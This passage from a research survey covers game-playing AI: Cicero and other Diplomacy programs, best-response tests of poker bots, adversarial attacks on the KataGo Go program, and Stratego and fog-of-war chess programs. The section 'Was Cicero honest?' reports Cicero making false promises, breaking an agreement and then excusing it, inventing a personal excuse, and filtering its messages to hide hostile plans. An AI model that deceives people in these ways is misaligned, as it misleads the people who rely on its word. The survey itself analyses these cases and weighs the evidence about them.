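| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
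| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA | 3.2% |

All four scores are below the 14.3% that equal players would average. Whichever program was outnumbered did badly, even when both had learned by the same method.

Players in Diplomacy have to agree on how to cooperate. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a unit next to a province that Cleo defends. They can take it if Ann attacks and Ben supports her, or if Ben attacks and Ann supports him. If both attack, they block each other, and if both offer support, nobody attacks. Either division of the work is an equilibrium. Copies of an agent that train together will all settle on the same one, and a newcomer who learned the other will fail to coordinate with them every time.

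The rules don't show which convention human players use, so a program can't discover it by playing itself for longer. The Lemonade Stand game has the same problem. This problem did not keep Pluribus from playing poker well, possibly because poker players have few chances to cooperate.

### Planning anchored to human play

A program that only imitates people learns their conventions but also their mistakes, and often plays worse than the people it copies. In chess, for example, a network trained on the games of players rated between 1900 and 1999 played below that level except in very fast games (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*).

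Their remedy, piKL, starts from the imitation network and moves away from it only when another action is worth enough. Let τ(a) be the probability that the network gives to action a, and let Q(a) be the action's estimated value. Then piKL chooses a with probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ λ)

where the symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to one. The number λ sets how strongly human habits hold the program back.

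Suppose people choose a usual move worth 0.2 90% of the time and an unusual move worth 0.5 10% of the time. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e^0.2 = 1.10 and 0.1 × e^0.5 = 0.16, which give probabilities of about 87% and 13%. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.9 × e^2 = 6.65 and 0.1 × e^5 = 14.84, which give probabilities of about 31% and 69%.

| λ | Usual move | Unusual move |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 10% |
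| 1 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.01 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

The formula gives the strategy that maximises the average value minus a penalty:

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ × Σ π(a) ln(π(a) ÷ τ(a))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a strategy is from the human one. With λ = 0.1, the 31/69 mixture has an average value of 0.41 and a penalty of 0.10, leaving 0.31. Copying people exactly has no penalty, but its average value is only 0.23. Always choosing the unusual move has an average value of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.23, leaving 0.27.

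In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on what everyone else does. The program therefore uses this formula to predict every player's orders, recalculates the values against those predictions and repeats, averaging as it goes. The result approaches an equilibrium of a modified game in which the penalty for departing from human habits applies to every player.

### Diplodocus

Meta's researchers then built piKL into self-play, so that their new program, Diplodocus, practised against opponents that kept to human conventions. Diplodocus modelled other players as varying in how closely they followed human habits, but chose its own moves with a very small λ. This let it plan for ordinary human behaviour without copying human mistakes.

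*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of two versions of a program in 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one program. The humans knew a program was playing but not which power it had, and the organisers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion. The ranks below are among the 43 people and programs that played at least five games, and are based on a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting powers.

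| Player | Rank | Games | Average score (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 50 | 27% ± 4% |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 13 | 25% ± 6% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 50 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 50 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | 50 | 13% ± 3% |

BRBot had trained to beat a bot that only imitated human play. DORA scored about as well as an average player would, which is consistent with the results against SearchBot.

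Diplodocus scored about three standard errors above an equal share, so it was clearly better than the average participant. But its lead over the best-ranked human was much smaller than the margin of error, and the researchers say the results do not conclusively show that it outperforms the best human players.

### How Cicero tied words to moves

Cicero played the full game, including the conversation between players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) describes a planner based on piKL and a language model that turned the planner's plans into messages. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It learned first from internet text and then from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.

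Cicero's planner guided its language model with an "intent", a list of planned orders for Cicero and for the person it was writing to. Cicero's own orders were the ones it meant to play that turn. For the recipient, it chose the orders that were best for Cicero among those the person was likely to accept. If the intent had Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write a message asking for that support. Cicero recalculated its plans whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest plan.

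To teach the model how messages relate to planned orders, the researchers had to label millions of old messages with the orders the writers had in mind. They trained a predictor on turns in which players seemed to be telling the truth, then used it to estimate what both sides would have done if the conversation had ended at each message. The orders people eventually played would have been unreliable labels, because some writers had lied and others had changed their minds. In a small test, the predictor's labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

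Expert players rated messages written for 126 game situations. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages to be consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the board nor the plan. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages as particularly good, compared with 21% of the other model's.

Other people's messages also affected Cicero's planning by changing the imitation probabilities, because people who have just agreed to a truce usually behave differently from people who have refused one. Cicero predicted what a person who had sent a given message would usually do, and estimated whether that person would gain by doing something else, without labeling the message true or false. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that England's fleet would withdraw, and it pulled back too. When England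 refused, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and stayed to defend. When England asked Cicero to abandon two valuable positions, Cicero moved its fleet away but kept its armies on the coast.

Several filters then checked each message before Cicero sent it:

- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense, and in a test they caught 83% of it.
- Another filter removed messages that made the planned orders seem less likely. It caught 65% of the faulty messages in a test, and removed 24% of all messages.
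- A value filter estimated how everyone would respond to a message and blocked those that would hurt Cicero. For example, it could stop Cicero from telling a neighbour about an attack on that neighbour. Experts preferred the messages it accepted 62% of the time.

### The 2022 league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It sent 5,277 messages to 82 opponents. webDiplomacy told its users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that these games included a program. After a game, one player mentioned a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts, but this did not lead to Cicero's detection.

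Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. This comparison slightly overstates its advantage, because a high score for one player lowers the scores of the other six. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

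By the standard in the first section, this was strong human play, not superhuman play. Cicero's opponents were whoever entered the league, and one regular participant ranked above it. Some later accounts go further. For example, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's Diplomacy work among examples of superhuman performance "as measured against top professionals", but neither the league nor the Diplodocus tournament supports that description.

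The short time limit may also have helped Cicero. Its developers concede that it sometimes contradicted its own plans, and suspect that people overlooked this because they were in a hurry and because they make similar mistakes themselves. Longer games involve more detailed negotiation, and Cicero considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn, not how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

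### Did Cicero win by talking?

The developers credit Cicero's success to the combination of planning and dialogue. Their league games can't separate the two, because Cicero always had both.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the effect of Cicero's messages from that of its strategy. They first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games the three sent Cicero's normal messages, in others only messages about moves, and in others random messages from old human games. The best kind of message gained only 0.2 supply centres more than the random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

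This is good evidence that the content of the messages mattered little among copies of Cicero, but weaker evidence about games with people. The copies already shared expectations about how to cooperate, so they had less need to talk. The interval also allows for a gain of almost one centre, when the average player holds about five.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then recruited players from Diplomacy forums for 24 games with Cicero. The players knew they were facing a program. They entered their planned moves before each negotiation, and the researchers counted a player as persuaded if the final orders included a move suggested in the negotiation that was not in the original plan.

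Human players' suggestions persuaded other humans 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's. Both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, so Cicero's lower success rate doesn't come from making more attempts. Some of the gap may be due to distrust of a program rather than weaker arguments, but players in the 2022 league had no such reason to distrust Cicero.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, and Wongkamjan and colleagues write that this strongly suggests "super-human strategy". That conclusion is too strong, because Cicero had more seats than its opponents. Two to four people played in each game and copies of Cicero filled the other places, so Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. If every player had been equally good, Cicero would have won about 14 games, and would have won 20 or more about one time in a hundred. Cicero was therefore probably better than these opponents. But the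 DORA experiments suggest that a person surrounded by copies of one program is at a disadvantage, even if the program does no better than people at an ordinary table.

The developers are probably right that a player needs some understanding of human conventions, since DORA scored no better than average without that understanding. Wongkamjan and colleagues make a good case that Cicero's advantage over people came mostly from tactics. Nobody has run the most direct test, a league in which Cicero plays the same kind of opponents with conversation in some games and without it in others.

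### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had reached human-level performance by controlling Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", although lying is common in Diplomacy. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues searched the game records and concluded instead that Cicero had become "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, whether or not a system has beliefs or goals of its own.

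Park and colleagues' strongest example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack before it made the promise. In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and said it had expected Russia to attack first. In a third case, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked about its absence, Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

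Cicero's design may explain these cases. Its messages were tied to its planned orders only for the current turn. For later turns, the intended moves behind its messages came from a model of what people usually do, so a promise about the future could sound human without matching what Cicero would do. These intents covered only moves, so they could not ensure that a remark about a girlfriend was true. The filter that compared messages with plans also missed about a third of the faulty messages in its test.

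This suggests that Cicero had no step that searched for useful lies, although its promise to England was still false. The closest thing was the value filter, which kept Cicero quiet about hostile plans. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) accepts that the developers aimed for honesty, but counts Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to believe.

The examples show that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to look for messages in which a player committed to a move and then didn't make it. They found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans and 1.5% of humans' messages to each other. Both rates are rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real and it could not detect broken alliances. Yet players thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared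 with 7.1% of other people's. They also lied more to Cicero, marking about 5% of their messages to it as deliberate lies, compared with about 2% of those to other people.

Cicero therefore kept its word often enough, compared with human players, to be fairly called "largely honest" rather than an "expert liar". But Park and colleagues also quote Mike Lewis, one of the developers, as claiming that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. The North Sea case is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless a backstab counts as intentional only when the program chose the lie because it was a lie.

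### Diplomacy programs since Cicero

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, also published in 2022 by researchers at DeepMind, describes programs that negotiate joint plans as formal contracts instead of in English. The contracts are binding at first. In later experiments, some programs can break their agreements, and others punish them for it. Formal contracts make trust easier to study, but they leave out the ambiguity of human conversation.

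Later programs have mostly built on language models. *Richelieu* (2024) presents agents that improve through self-play. *DipLLM* (2025) adapts a language model to no-press Diplomacy. The model chooses orders for one unit at a time, because a whole turn has too many possible combinations. Extra training helped a lot with these single-unit choices but little with whole-turn ones.

DipLLM's tests included games against six copies of DipNet, the imitation program from 2019. This is a low standard, since SearchBot scored 49% against six copies of DipNet in the 2021 experiments and even DORA scored 23%. Good results against DipNet don't show that a program could match Diplodocus or do well with people.

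Other recent work, such as *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), studies how general-purpose language models play the game. As of 2026, no purpose-built successor seems to have repeated Cicero's test in a league of human players, and none has played a long series against the world's best players.

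## Opponents who look for weaknesses, 2016–2026

A program can beat every person it plays and still lose badly to an opponent built to beat it. Matches measure a program's average strength against the opponents it happens to face. Its worst-case strength is how it does against a best response, the strategy that does best against it. Average strength can be much higher than worst-case strength because few opponents come close to a best response. Human players found such a gap in OpenAI Five, which one team beat ten times, and possibly in AlphaStar. Since 2016, researchers have also built opponents solely to find these gaps.

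### A cheap test for poker programs

Nobody can compute an exact best response in heads-up no-limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised a substitute called local best response. It plays ordinary hands against a program and is given the program's strategy but not its cards. The strategy is how likely the program is to fold, call or raise with each possible hand.

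The test begins by treating all the hands the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescales the results to add up to one. When it is the test's turn, it estimates the value of each option by assuming that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. If it has nothing to call, the value of a bet is

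F × P + (1 − F) × [W × (P + b) − (1 − W) × b]

where P is the pot, b the bet, F the chance that the program folds and W the test's chance of winning if the program calls.

Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the test has a weak hand that would win 30% of the time if both players checked to the end. Checking is worth 30 chips. Suppose also that the program would fold 60% of its possible hands to a bet of 100, and that the weak hand would win 10% of the time against the rest. Betting is then worth 60 + 0.4 × (20 − 90) = 32 chips, so the test bets.

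Because the test looks only one action ahead, it often misses better plays. But it plays legal poker, so on average it cannot win more than a best response would. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability. (Both sides play each position equally often, so an equilibrium strategy would break even.)

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. They also tested a program that did not group cards but had only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. The table shows the test's average winnings in mbb/hand with three sets of options. In the sets that allowed betting, the test bet only in the last two rounds, because it tended to bet too early otherwise.

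| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| No card grouping, two bet sizes | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs would have lost less to a best response by folding every hand, which loses only 750 mbb/hand. Yet the margins between the top three programs in 2016 were all under 24 mbb/hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but did worse on the best-response test, so the two measures rank these programs differently.

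Most of the losses came from grouping cards. The Hyperborean programs still lost more than 4,700 mbb/hand when the test used only bet sizes in their abstractions, so that they never had to round a bet. The program that did not group cards did well until the test used bet sizes it had not prepared for.

The test can also miss weaknesses. Against that program, with pot-sized and all-in bets, it lost 536 mbb/hand, although a full best response would have won 90. DeepStack's developers also used local best response and found no weakness. Their result is good evidence that DeepStack did not share the gross errors of earlier programs, but it puts no upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability.

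### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, both players see the whole board, so a program's weaknesses cannot come from uncertainty about the position. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Visits per move measure the amount of search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

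They trained attackers to beat it in the following way:

- The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
- When it planned a move, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.
- It started from random play against an early version of KataGo without search, and moved on to later versions and more search as it began to win.

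The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against early passes, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won every game against KataGo without search, 97.3% at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, though the last figure comes from only 50 games. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than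 an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the attacker. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used its plan without computer help, winning 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not built. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win. The same plan worked against Leela Zero, a different Go program, at 100,000 visits.

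KataGo's network judges large rings poorly. They are rare in normal games, so it got little practice with them in self-play. More search helps, but the search relies on the same network. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

Self-play leaves programs easier to exploit in some games than in others. *GARIP* (2026), a paper on self-play training, froze programs for several board games and trained a new opponent to beat each of them. In one game, the opponent's win rate fell from 52% to 28% as the program's self-play continued, but in Connect Four it stayed at 79%.

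### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

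Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tried two other repairs. The table shows the results of ring attacks after further training against each repaired program.

| Repair | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice from ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice from ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
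| Practice from ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

In each round of the nine-round repair, the researchers trained an attacker, taught the program to beat it, and then trained a new attacker against the improved program. The final program rarely lost to the earlier attackers, but the last attacker beat it 42% of the time after training with about a quarter as much computation as the program. Tseng and colleagues also tested the idea that KataGo's type of network could not judge large groups because it processes the board in small neighbourhoods. They built a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness.

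In another attack, which does not use rings, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and cannot legally recapture. The attack was trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it did worse when KataGo searched more.

The repairs did increase the computation needed for attacks. Another new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. So far, the programs have learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general, even though a human player would find the variations minor and equally easy to defend against.

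### Measuring exploitability in larger games

Exploitability is hard to calculate, so researchers have usually compared training methods on tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, or by playing the resulting programs against each other. Head-to-head play can mislead, as the Go results show. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026) introduced software that calculates exact exploitability for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets, in under two minutes on an ordinary computer.

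One game is Liar's Dice, in which players bid on the total of everyone's hidden dice. The other four are versions of noughts and crosses and of Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a board.

Rudolph and colleagues compared specialised game-theoretic methods with policy-gradient methods, general-purpose algorithms that make an action more likely when it does better than expected. Many researchers had assumed that policy-gradient methods would fail at hidden-information games because plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies. The team tried 50 settings of seven algorithms on each game, then ran the best five settings ten more times, for 7,000 training runs in all. The three policy-gradient methods did about equally well, and none of the specialised methods outperformed them. The CFR-based method was uncompetitive in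 every game.

One of the three, magnetic mirror descent, shows how a simple method can avoid going round in circles. Its next strategy π is the one that maximises

Σ π(a) q(a) − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_old)

where q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and KL is the same measure of distance between strategies that piKL uses. The reference strategy ρ can be an even mixture of all actions, where piKL used human habits. The last term penalises large changes from the previous strategy. In the pennies game, a player chasing the opponent's latest habit would be pulled back towards half and half by the first penalty, and the second would keep each swing small.

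Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only one version of most specialised approaches, and early experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have improved with more training. The results are good evidence that researchers had underrated simple methods, but weaker evidence about full-size poker.

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new policy-gradient method on three of the same games and found its exploitability more than 15% lower than that of tuned rivals. For heads-up no-limit hold'em they had to rely on a match, in which their program beat a 2022 version of Slumbot by 33 ± 19 mbb/hand over a million hands. They do not call this win decisive, and it is weak evidence of worst-case strength, since local best response beat the 2016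 Slumbot by more than a hundred times that margin.

### How the defences compare

An equilibrium calculation with a proven bound, like the one behind Cepheus, gives the strongest protection, but it only works for games small enough to check. Libratus's guarantees were only relative to its blueprint, and nobody knows how exploitable the blueprint was.

Search during play needs no such check, but it offers less certainty. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) describes a program that learns a simplified model of a game and uses it to plan during play. In small games, planning made it less exploitable than a program trained alongside it that did not plan. In large games, it beat that program up to 80% of the time, but this measures average strength rather than exploitability. KataGo's losses show that search can fail when the evaluations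 it relies on are wrong.

A league of exploiters, like AlphaStar's, finds some weaknesses before an opponent does, but it can protect a program only from those it has had time to find. Wang and colleagues suggest that a league might be more robust than ordinary self-play, though it would take more computation. Nobody appears to have tried a full league on KataGo, but the nine-round repair was a similar approach, and the program could still be beaten afterward. In the 2026 comparison, a method called PSRO, which also trains new opponents against a growing pool of strategies, was mostly uncompetitive.

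### When one side has time to study the other

An opponent with a copy of a fixed program has a large advantage. Local best response needed the program's probabilities for every hand, and the Go attackers needed months of computing time playing against a copy. Once an attack exists, other people may need much less to use it, as Pelrine's wins show. Keeping a program private helps but may not be enough, because an attack developed on a public program can work on a private one with similar weaknesses. Libratus's opponents had no copy, so their defeat is weak evidence of how it would have done against someone who had one.

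A program that can study its opponents can repair its own weaknesses during a contest, as Libratus did overnight. The Go results suggest that this takes few resources once an attack is known. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update while an attacker is still learning, but did not test any. The program would also have to lose some games before it had anything to learn from, which matters little over 120,000 hands of poker but a great deal in a contest of only a few games.

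Trying to exploit the opponent is riskier than repairing weaknesses. The Go attacker, an extreme example of a program specialised against one opponent, loses to beginners. An opponent who expected a poker program to adapt could also trap it by bluffing too often until it adjusted, then stopping.

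## Stratego, fog-of-war chess and Generals.io, 2022–2026

A Texas hold'em player holds one of only 1,326 possible pairs of cards, so the poker program DeepStack could store a probability and a value for every pair. In Stratego and fog-of-war chess, the opponent's hidden pieces could be arranged in far too many ways for this approach. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers found other ways to play these two games and Generals.io, an online strategy game. Three of their four programs beat top human players.

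### Why the poker methods did not scale

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their own 40 squares. Most pieces have a rank, and when two pieces meet, both players see what they are and the lower one usually leaves the board. Bombs and the Flag cannot move, and a player who captures the enemy Flag wins. Some pieces are identical, so the number of possible arrangements for one player is

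40! ÷ (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33

Each Stratego player can arrange their pieces in about 10^33 ways at the start of the game. A computer that checked a billion of these arrangements a second would need more than 10^16 years to check them all. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10^66 arrangements for each player, but that is the number for both players together.

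Fog-of-war chess uses the ordinary pieces, but players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. There is no check, and a player wins by capturing the king. The list of positions a player considers possible is usually manageable. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports that its program had an average of 17,264 positions to consider.

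Subgame solving in poker uses the common-knowledge set, which is larger than the list of positions White considers possible. It starts with that list, adds every position Black would consider possible in any of those, then every position White would consider possible in any of the new ones, and so on. In heads-up hold'em the whole set has at most 1.6 million pairs of hands, because both players see the same public cards and bets. In fog-of-war chess, neither player knows what the other has seen, so the set grows quickly. Zhang and Sandholm found two positions that are connected by a chain of nine such steps, even though each side has made only two moves in both. They also described a position with all the pawns locked together, in which each player could have arranged the other pieces in about 2 × 10^9 ways, so the common-knowledge set has about 4 × 10^18 positions.

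### DeepNash: learning without search

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, avoids the problem by not searching. Its neural network chooses each move based on DeepNash's own pieces, the types that each enemy piece could still be and the last 40 moves. It learned by playing itself, without human games.

Self-play alone can cycle through strategies without settling on one, so Perolat and colleagues used a method called regularised Nash dynamics. It penalises players for moving away from a reference strategy, which is an earlier strategy of the program itself. Training settles on the strategy given by the formula that piKL used in Diplomacy, with the reference strategy in place of human habits and a number η in place of λ. This new strategy becomes the next reference, and the process repeats.

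Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with the pennies game, in which Ann wins if the coins match. Both players' reference strategy is to show heads 99.9% of the time, and η is 0.2. Training settles with Ann showing heads 90% of the time and Ben 26%. With those figures as the new reference, the formula gives 47% and 39%, and the next round gives 48% and 50%. The strategies themselves approach the equilibrium, in which both players show heads half the time, so DeepNash does not need to average all its past strategies as CFR does. The mathematical guarantee covers only the exact calculation, which DeepNash's network approximates.

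The trained network still gave a small probability to bad moves. An opponent could have made harmless waiting moves until the network played one, so the researchers trained it further with the least likely moves removed.

DeepNash learned to bluff. In one game it chased an enemy 8 with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent sent a Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout. In another position, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8 but had revealed none of its remaining pieces, while its opponent had revealed most of its own strongest pieces. DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won.

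In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, an online games site, and reached third place in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. This is good evidence that it was better than most players there, but weaker evidence of how it compared with the best in the world. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that its final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

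Sokota and colleagues had built a rival program, but these results support their criticism. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

### How Ataraxos searches

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, also learned Stratego from random play, but it searches before each move. Its training used magnetic mirror descent, one of the simple methods that did well in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. Four of the six researchers behind Ataraxos had worked on that study.

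The penalty for moving away from a random reference strategy and the size of each update both started large and shrank during training. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost variety. It then learned little more and was often easy to exploit. When they reduced the penalty too slowly, the program stayed weak.

One of Ataraxos's networks learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them. A third, the belief network, then learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play games in which their identities were recorded. It guesses the pieces one at a time, basing each guess on the earlier ones, so Ataraxos can draw likely arrangements without calculating a probability for each of the 10^33 possible arrangements.

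To choose a move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It draws a sample of possible boards from the belief network.
2. It tries each candidate move on the sampled boards, then uses the move network to play both sides for up to 40 turns in total.
3. It estimates the result from each position it reaches, and averages the estimates for each candidate move.
4. It uses those averages for one more step of magnetic mirror descent, which changes its strategy for this decision only.
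5. It picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

With the settings from its matches, the formula in the previous section makes step 4 equivalent to

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(10/11) × (reference probability)^(1/11) × exp(value ÷ 0.022)

Suppose the network would play move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, and the reference strategy gives both moves the same probability. Values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the search rates B 0.03 higher than A, the probability of B rises to 53%. If it rates B 0.1 higher, the probability rises to 96%.

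The old probabilities matter because the search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos's own network. Search raised the network's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, a gap at which the stronger player would normally score about two thirds of the points. When the researchers removed the penalty for moving away from the network's strategy, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the rating without search. The program had begun to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

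Replacing the belief network with guesses that assumed random play lowered the rating by 70 points. Each rating had a margin of error of about 40 points, so the benefit of learned guesses is less certain than that of the penalty.

Unlike safe subgame solving, this search does not compute the opponent's best response to the new strategy, so it has no comparable guarantee. It also makes only one improvement step, which limits how much extra computing time can help.

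### Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. In 2025 he played 20 games against the program Ataraxos over three weeks, losing 15, drawing 4 and winning 1. He knew that the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. If the two had been equally good and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would be about 1 in 4,000.

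Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. DeepNash had a lower win rate two years earlier, with 19 wins in 28 games, but it faced different opponents.

The researchers used the same design for Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side. Without search, the program beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws, a margin that could easily have been luck. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. Niemeijer had more experience of its style by then, so the comparison probably understates how much search helped.

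In the full game, Ataraxos meets the first section's standard for superhuman play. The match is weaker evidence of its worst-case strength, because although Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses, he, unlike the Go attackers, had no copy of the program to practise against. The researchers have since published their code, which should make that kind of test easier.

### How Obscuro searches

Zhang and Sandholm's fog-of-war chess program, Obscuro, lists the positions that are possible given what it has seen, but it avoids listing the much larger common-knowledge set.

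On each turn, Obscuro samples a few hundred of the possible positions and adds them to what it saved from its previous search. It also keeps positions that the opponent might consider possible, but discards those that come up only through further steps of reasoning, such as what the opponent might think Obscuro considers possible. This method is called knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving (KLUSS). "Unfrozen" means that Obscuro can also change its own strategy in the positions that only the opponent considers possible. An earlier version of the method held that strategy fixed.

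One of Obscuro's bluffs shows why it needs to consider the positions its opponent thinks are possible. As White, it took a piece with a bishop that nothing defended. Obscuro knew the exact position, so a search of that position alone would have shown Black capturing the bishop. But Black could not see White's queen, which might have been defending the bishop. Black could not recapture without risking its queen, so Obscuro's capture was a good move.

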